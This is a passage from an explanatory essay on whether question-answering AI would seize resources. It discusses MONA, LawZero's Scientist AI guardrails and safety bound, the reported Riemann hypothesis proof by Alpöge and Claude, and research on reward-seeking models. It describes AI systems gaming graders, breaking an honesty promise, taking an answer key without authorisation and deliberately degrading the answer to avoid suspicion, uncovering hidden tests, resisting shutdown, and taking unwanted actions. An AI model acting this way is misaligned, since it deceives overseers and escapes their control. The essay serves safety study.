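| Search | 65% | 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65 |
| Rent a second computer | 85% | 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 |
| Steal 100 computers; the overseer notices and gives no approval | Nearly 100% | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Steal 100 computers; the overseer sees only an idle day | Nearly 100% | 0 + 0.61 = 0.61 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the theft, assuming that nobody takes the computers back. MONA favours renting, which the overseer understands and accepts. Under MONA, even a theft that the overseer never notices has a lower reward than spending the day searching for the proof, because the first day's reward doesn't count the proof that the stolen computers would almost certainly find on the second day.

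This protection depends on the length of a step. If the system could steal the 100 computers in an hour, it would have 23 hours left to use them, and its chance of finding the proof that same day would be above 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps safely shorter than the time a system would need to do unacceptable harm, and short enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. Steps would have to be very short for a system that can rent or break into servers within minutes.

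With short steps, the overseer has to judge a mathematical search piece by piece. Suppose the system has a strange idea that would take a day to develop and would raise its chance of finding the proof to 90%. If the overseer sees no point in the idea and treats the day as idle, the system's reward for that day is 0.61, the same as for the unnoticed theft, and the system goes back to its ordinary search.

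## Training a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers

Counterfactual, competitive and myopic objectives all change what a system can gain from an answer's effects. A more ambitious plan is to train a system that has no preference about those effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, as an idealised theoretical scientist might, without trying to bring anything about. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that is developing the idea.

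The proposal treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into three parts: the actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort pictures by matching its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give errors about cats twice the weight of errors about dogs. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few possible actions and no goals about the world.

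### From claims to probabilities

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers would prepare the data, train the Predictor and control what it releases.

The dataset separates facts from claims. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements go in as facts. If a newspaper prints "The company is insolvent", the dataset records that the newspaper wrote this on a certain date. Whether the company is insolvent is an unknown that the Predictor has to estimate.

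Suppose 10% of similar companies are insolvent, and the newspaper prints such a story about 80% of insolvent companies and 5% of solvent ones. The story raises the probability of insolvency to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. If a rival's blog makes the accusation equally often whether or not it is true, its post leaves the probability at 10%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained to imitate this text would start repeating the claim, while one trained on the separated records would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

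The separation is also meant to keep human goals out of the system. An ordinary language model learns to continue a sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" as its writer might, whereas the Predictor has to explain why somebody wrote it.

Training then moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the data and a prior. The prior gives every theory a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit in the theory's description. A theory that is 10 bits longer than another therefore has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to end up with the same weight. The posterior averages the predictions of all theories, using their weights after the data are taken into account. If two theories share all the weight equally, and one gives a company a 10% chance of going bankrupt while the other gives it 50%, the answer is 30%.

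Nobody can compute this average exactly over all theories, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. A second network, the Explainer, suggests unknown facts that may be relevant to a question, such as whether the company has missed a loan payment. The Predictor estimates how likely each suggestion is to be true and uses these estimates to improve its answer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral, since it can check misleading suggestions from the Explainer.

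Finally, ordinary computer code called the scaffold determines what happens to the answer. It can use a guardrail, which queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold amount. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, and a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% adds 0.69. For rare harms, the rule therefore limits the factor by which an answer may multiply the probability of harm.

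### What the training forbids

The safety argument depends on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's deployed answers never influence which system is selected. Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among its saved versions never favour a Predictor because of what its answers caused, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

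Consequence-invariant training excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results, which can teach a system to seek reward. It also excludes the much more ordinary practice of keeping whichever startup forecaster scores best on real companies. In the earlier example, that practice favoured the forecaster that rounded 10% down to 0%. The designers would instead have to choose between forecasters by how well each fits a fixed dataset.

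The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Its training would penalise it for misjudging how investors react to a forecast, but not for a forecast that makes them react badly. Its answers have only what philosophers call a belief's direction of fit, meaning that they are supposed to match the world rather than change it.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider swaps that leave the past unchanged and exchange possible futures that are equally likely under the prior. Consequence-invariant training must treat a Predictor the same way after any such swap, so it cannot favour a Predictor for bringing about one of two equivalent futures.

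One of their examples is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the Predictor's announced chance, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +5 would announce 75% whenever the marker was left of +5, including at +3 and −3. But left and right are equivalent in this setup, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3, and can't steer the marker to +5 from both places.

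The same rule would allow a Predictor to steer the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. They require only the training process to be symmetric, not the Predictor itself, because they expect a partly trained Predictor to make lopsided errors.

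The requirement becomes harder to meet over several generations of Predictors. The designers may add the observed effects of one Predictor's answers to the dataset for the next. If those records include what the Predictor announced, the next one can learn how people react to announcements. If they include only the outcomes, it may treat outcomes shaped by forecasts as if no forecast had been made. Selection can also happen outside training. If customers abandon forecasters whose predictions fail, and developers copy the ones that survive, this selection will favour self-fulfilling forecasts even if every training run meets the requirement.

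### A bound with two factors

Training could produce a dangerous network before it reaches its target, even if the target is harmless. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its whole deployment behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The harm might be, for example, that the system copies itself to an outside server.

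They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, each containing those about equally far from the posterior by the training objective's measure. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are initialised at random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

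The table illustrates the bound with invented numbers, for C_bad = 1,000.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest share after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Low | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 million | 90% |

Averaging the third column, weighted by the fourth, gives a probability of at most 0.00000027. The bound uses the worst band for every case, which makes R_shell one in a billion and the limit one in a million. The proof generalizes this calculation by showing that if no band's share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, the average of those shares can't either.

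How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on its two factors. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

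The result in that example depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, though. Suppose a single misunderstanding, such as mistaking a user's growing dependence on the chatbot for recovery, would cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 1,000 has this misunderstanding, R_shell is at least 0.001. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound is then 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues accept that the dangerous share could be much larger if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

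They argue that C_bad is small because no training signal favours the dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if the properties that make a network easy to train also tend to make it dangerous. Researchers could test for this by checking whether quantities available to the training program, such as the size of its updates, predict dangerous behaviour among equally accurate networks.

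Nobody can compute either factor directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling is especially hard in the bands that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant and that the inequality holds if C_bad is finite. They argue informally that both factors in the inequality are small. A simpler result, which does not involve either factor, is that with enough computing the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This assumes that training converges and that the posterior is safe behind its guardrail. The paper measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it would not count a hazard for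 which the dataset contains no evidence.

### Answers that affect what they predict

The 2025 proposal handled self-fulfilling forecasts with counterfactual questions, so Heitzig's objection that the answer describes the wrong world also applies to it. The 2026 version instead treats each released answer as an action and has the Predictor predict its consequences.

For the founder's startup, the Predictor would estimate the chance of success under each forecast the oracle might announce. The correct estimate is 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 31% if it announces 40%. Each question has only one correct answer, so the Predictor can't choose among several, and training doesn't reward it for exaggerating. If it is asked about an announcement of 0%, its best answer is 5%, even though an ordinary forecaster would have scored better by announcing 0%.

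These estimates need evidence about how people react. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem.

The scaffold must then choose among 10%, 80% and 90%, the three announcements that would come true. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the designers count the company's failure as the harm, that rule selects 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences and picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the least confident number, the rule selects 80%, the unstable answer. The two rules would therefore lead to different outcomes for the founder. Heitzig would replace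 this human judgement with set-valued answers.

In some cases, such as the Covid example, no forecast comes true once announced. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, but even the best one, 50%, is off by 50 percentage points. Withholding the forecast would probably be more useful than publishing it.

### Hidden goals, unspoken knowledge and mislabelled facts

A network might develop an inner optimiser, a learned process with its own goal, even if nothing in its training rewards having one. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound covers dangerous answers whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error, because in both cases the network has to make a rare, coordinated set of mistakes.

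This reply assumes that mistakes are independent, but a single goal could coordinate thousands of them, just as a single misunderstanding could. The Predictor also has to model people who plan and deceive, so parts of its network may learn to plan, and that planning could be used for other goals. The 2025 proposal adds that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and uses computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. But the length penalty applies to theories about the world and doesn't directly penalise a goal stored in the network's weights.

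Another objection is that the network may encode information it never puts into words. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The design addresses part of this problem by making the Explainer state its reasons in ordinary language. Whenever the data contain a claim, one of the Explainer's possible explanations must be that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each stated reason a probability, and training penalises reasons that don't fit together or don't support the answer.

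Bengio and colleagues concede that some knowledge might never surface in this way. They reply that a network would be dangerous only if it acted on such knowledge through coordinated wrong answers, which again brings the argument to R_shell and C_bad.

A more practical gap is that the paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished method. The requirements are demanding because the Predictor treats a recorded fact as certain. If the program that sorts the text mislabeled the newspaper's story as a direct observation, the Predictor would give the company's insolvency a probability of 100% instead of 64%. Bengio and colleagues propose treating doubtful sources as claims by default and checking for suspicious records. They also suggest testing whether the trained Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated.

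Researchers have used these statistical methods to train networks that generate causal theories in roughly the proportions the posterior requires, but as of the 2025 proposal they had done so only in narrow domains with short theories. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that LawZero was building and testing Scientist AI piece by piece. The July paper offers a theoretical case and proposes experiments. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as resting on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee.

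### Where the search for a proof takes place

Suppose LawZero had trained a Predictor before Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and asked it whether the hypothesis was true. The ideal posterior gives a provable statement a probability of 1, but a real Predictor might answer 95% because it hasn't worked out the proof. Bengio and colleagues call the missing 5% computational uncertainty, because it comes entirely from limited computation.

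More computing would therefore improve the answer, as in the story of the machine that dismantles the solar system. But the Predictor doesn't choose how much computing it gets, and nothing in its training rewards it for trying to get more. Fornasiere and colleagues write that Scientist AI has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". If the training works as intended, the Predictor answers 95% and stops, though its developers may want to buy more computers.

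The mathematician who asked for a proof still doesn't have one. Bengio and colleagues give the example that the Explainer could suggest proof sketches and the Predictor could judge each step. This can support a better estimate, but probabilities don't prove the result. If a sketch has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be right given the ones before it, the whole sketch has only a 37% chance of being right. Even if each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's formal proof were 99.9999% likely to be right, the chance of them all being right would be about one in 24 million.

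In Scientist AI, the scaffold or people must search for the missing lemmas, run the Lean proof checker, abandon bad approaches and decide what to try next. The design therefore removes the predictor's reason to seize computers, but it moves the search, where that reason first arose, to another part of the system.

With a simple scaffold, people can read the code and see where it stops. The scaffold could, for example, prompt the Explainer for 1,000 possible lemmas, have the Predictor rank them, use 10 units of computing on the best and then report whether it has a proof. The computing limit is part of the program, which has no learned tendency to get around it. Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the Explainer either.

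A fixed program of this kind may not be good enough for the hardest problems, and designers would then be tempted to let a learned component direct the search. Bengio and colleagues say that success for any learned component that chooses tools should mean a lower training loss, not an effect on the world. But using more computing power is one of the most reliable ways to lower that loss. If a component learns to value only a lower loss and can rent servers, all the premises of the Riemann argument may apply to it.

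The guardrail meant to stop such a component from doing harm has to detect harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the harm is the system gaining control of far more computing than its operators intended, and each server it rents adds 0.01 to the log-odds of this. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail approves every rental. After 1,000 rentals the log-odds have risen by 10, raising the probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. The designers would have to work out that budget for each system, and the guardrail would have to estimate very small risks accurately.

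The 2025 proposal has a related plan for scientific research, in which a separate network would suggest experiments and people would carry them out. The network would favour experiments expected to give the most information about which theory is right. An experiment can be both very informative and very dangerous, so the proposal puts a guardrail on the suggestions as well. For a mathematical question, the most informative "experiment" may be an enormous calculation.

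The scaffold may also use an AI agent that is not fully trusted. If developers had rewarded this agent only for finished proofs during training, it could be much like the machine in the Riemann story, but the Predictor would check its plans. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so a prover far better than any mathematician would need a Predictor at least as capable. An outside essay, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, predicts that if the programme succeeds, it will run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

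Bengio has since put less weight on the contrast between Scientist AI and agents. When the interviewer Robert Wiblin suggested that the design was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said that people had missed this partly because of how he had presented it. The July argument doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero says it is currently researching.

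## What question-answering AI systems have done so far

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem given to the machine in the thought experiment. The work took about six weeks and caused none of the planetary destruction that the thought experiment imagines. The proof is strong evidence of what AI systems can do. Tests of models in cases where the right action differs from the one that earns a good grade are better evidence of what such systems aim at.

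### Six weeks of work

According to Anthropic, Claude was asked in August 2026 to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and found a smaller new result instead. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague then examined the work.

The successful attempt ran from October 6 to November 16. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Alpöge and Claude tried various approaches before a combination of methods led to a breakthrough on November 15. A day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions.

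Alpöge describes the idea in a four-page note, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a single point. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most 10 zeros counted this way, so it can vanish five times over at no more than two points. Multiplicity is closely tied to differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is 1,000 when X is a million.

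Alpöge describes guiding the work towards the right setting by combining two ideas from a toy problem, and says Claude moved far ahead near the end. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* adds that Claude did much of the technical work, and that Alpöge admits knowing little about automorphic forms, the field on which the proof rests. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. In the thought experiment, no person guides the machine.

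The thought experiment is about computing power, and outsiders can't easily estimate how much this proof used. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so the company presumably supplied the computers.

According to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve another Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. OpenAI chose to devote that much computing to a mathematical question, so the agents had no need to seize it.

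### How people checked the proof

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. A Lean proof can mislead even when every step is valid, because the code may prove a slightly different statement from the one claimed or rest on an unproved assumption. CzechCrunch reports that people had recently found faults like these in some of OpenAI's published Lean proofs.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file without an error and ran the proof through checkers written independently of Lean's own. According to Head Topics, nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Another checker, lean4lean, hit a limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted those too after Sutherland raised the limit.

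unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the checkers used two separate comparison tools to check that the statement hadn't been swapped for a different one. The tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, and the article adds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of people recompiled the code themselves. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few extra checks were still running on November 22, the day after the certification, including a second pass over the whole proof with Lean's standard kernel, the small program that checks each step.

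The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs have unnoticed bugs. How unlikely that is depends on whether the programs could share a bug. If each of three checkers independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bad proof, all three would accept it one time in a billion. If there were also a one in a million chance of a flaw common to all three, that flaw would account for nearly all of the remaining doubt, and a fourth checker of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Mint reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This shifts the doubt to those formal proofs and to the hardware.

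A machine whose only goal was to settle the question would still have a reason to run the fourth checker. Mathematicians are now trying to understand the argument. According to early reports, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hürriyet's *Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyuran Levent Alpöge* reports that he later called that figure a joke but accepted the criticism that the code is untidy. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published a draft guide to the methods.

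The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no proof could have met them by then.

### A warning about ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told the story of the Riemann machine in 2001, called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In the statement that thezvi reproduces, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the situation to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can build a weapon from it yet, but the same production line might enrich it further.

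The result came much sooner than most people expected. A week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected it in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within about 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Reviewing the mistake, Claude noted that it should have taken the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist.

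Understanding AI suggests, less alarmingly, that the intelligence that solves such problems might not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. This would limit what AI can do, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky, whose claim is about work that people can test. Nobody can score a wedding plan automatically, but a lot of AI research consists of writing code and measuring whether a model improves, which is far closer to proving theorems.

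The story of the Riemann machine depends on a motive as well as the ability Yudkowsky warns about. The proof barely tests the part about motive, because nothing suggests that Claude had a proof as its only goal. Claude had learned from human writing and many other tasks, and it was working with a mathematician who set the direction.

The system's good behaviour during those six weeks would also be weak evidence even if its goals were unknown. As in the earlier proof-search example, even a single-minded system with generous computing and a promising approach would gain little from theft and could lose the proof, so one would expect it to behave about as well as a system that is not single-minded.

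The failed attempt in August is somewhat more informative. Claude stopped with the question still open, wrote up a lesser result and asked for a human check. A system whose only goal was to prove the hypothesis would have no use for the lesser result except as a step towards the proof. But the account comes from the company that makes the model, and a system that has no way to get more computers may stop because it has run out of things to try.

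### Whose wishes a trained model follows

Developers train many AI systems on questions whose answers a program can grade. They hope this teaches a model to solve problems, but it might instead teach the model to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Reward-seeking is close to the score goal, one of the five goals that "answer this question" could mean. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues a high score behaves like one that pursues what they intend.

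To test whether models were trying to please the grader or the users, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If each copy writes code the way its grader supposedly prefers, a wish to please users can't explain the result.

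The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. They also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model must either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task. Half of the copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise. The last column gives the odds of a broken promise under the first belief divided by the odds under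 the second.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A model guided only by its grade would break the promise every time in the first case and never in the second, and one guided only by the leadership's wishes would do the opposite. The late version comes close to the grade-guided pattern. It broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any of the documents, so it already acted much as if the grader rewarded finishing.

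The coding-style tests gave similar results. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model. Training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

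These are good experiments because they change one belief and measure the effect. They mostly cover coding, where this kind of training is heaviest, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that the public used. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model pursues a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

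### Going after the answer key

Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model. While working on a graded problem, the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then handed in a solution it had deliberately made worse, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Spoiling the answer is stronger evidence about the model's aims than copying the answer key. Copying would serve either a goal of correct output or a goal of scoring well, but a system whose only goal was correct output would have submitted the perfect answer. Spoiling it makes sense for a system whose goal depends on what somebody concludes from the answer. This is a single episode in which a model took information it had no right to and hid the fact, which is one of the two routes by which a question-answering system could come to act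 on the world.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behaviour, including playing down problems with the work, as routine in current systems.

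Some models take the grader into account without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning referred to grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it earn reward.

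How far the habit spreads beyond graded work matters for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who in August 2026 trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including flawed ones that encouraged cheating. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated often and inventively on benchmarks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

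This is reassuring about ordinary conversation but less so about mathematics, because a request for a proof that Lean will check is one of the clearest examples of a graded task. If models have separate habits for graded work, those habits would appear in the search for a proof.

### How a habit spreads in training

A model can pick up a habit that its developers never meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, if training copies each kind of response in proportion to its reward, then

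change in how common the trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with high reward. When the association is positive, the trait becomes more common, even if it isn't one of the criteria for reward. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain some reasoning about the grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives a rise of about 6 points, which brings the share to 26%. After ten such rounds it reaches 88%.

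The experiments used small language models. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how strongly a second, unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The equation closely matched the trait's rise. The trait never spread when no response showed it at the start, however useful it would have been.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on December 3, 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a more general framework for separating and measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for the same total computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

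An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model gets ten rounds of training. Each round triples the odds that the model uses a trick that works only for that round's kind of task. Attending to the grader helps with every task, but each round raises the odds of it by only 40%. If all ten rounds use the same kind of task, the odds of the trick grow about 59,000-fold and those of attending to the grader 29-fold. If each round uses a different kind, the odds of each trick only triple, while those of attending to the grader still grow 29-fold, provided that the habit carries over fully from one task to the next.

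An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. In the model, each time this reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed grows by a constant factor.

Varied training therefore works against a fixation on finished proofs, but the tasks all still end in a grade. Myopic training such as MONA would not change this, since a model can try to please the grader of a single step.

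### From grades to computers

Evidence that an AI will cheat a grader is only indirect evidence that it will take over computers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes, including one game where a model could tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. All of the loopholes were inside the task the researchers had set.

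Long tasks give a system more opportunity to do things its users didn't want. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model built to work on its own for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use, which the company's existing tests had not caught. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. It attributes the extra risk to persistence, which also makes such a model useful for hard problems. Schlatter and colleagues have also found that some models working on set problems resisted being shut down.

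These systems are persistent, which makes the Riemann story more plausible than it would be for a program that gives up easily. A persistent system keeps looking for ways around obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power. But persistence alone does not determine what the system will refuse to do.

The Price equation suggests one reason training might not directly teach a model to seize computers. If no response in training ever obtains extra machines, training can't reinforce doing so. It can still reinforce a general habit of doing whatever raises the grade, because that habit earns higher grades on ordinary tasks. A model with that habit could take extra computers the first time it had both a hard enough question and access to them.

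A direct test would give a model a hard question and let it buy more computing at a stated price. A model that weighs the price should stop buying when another unit no longer improves its chances enough to justify it. The researchers could then add a second source that is free and within the model's reach, but that it is not permitted to use. If the model buys sensibly from the first source and leaves the second alone, it is giving weight to something besides the answer. It is behaving like the Riemann machine on a small scale if it turns to the second source as soon as the question gets hard.
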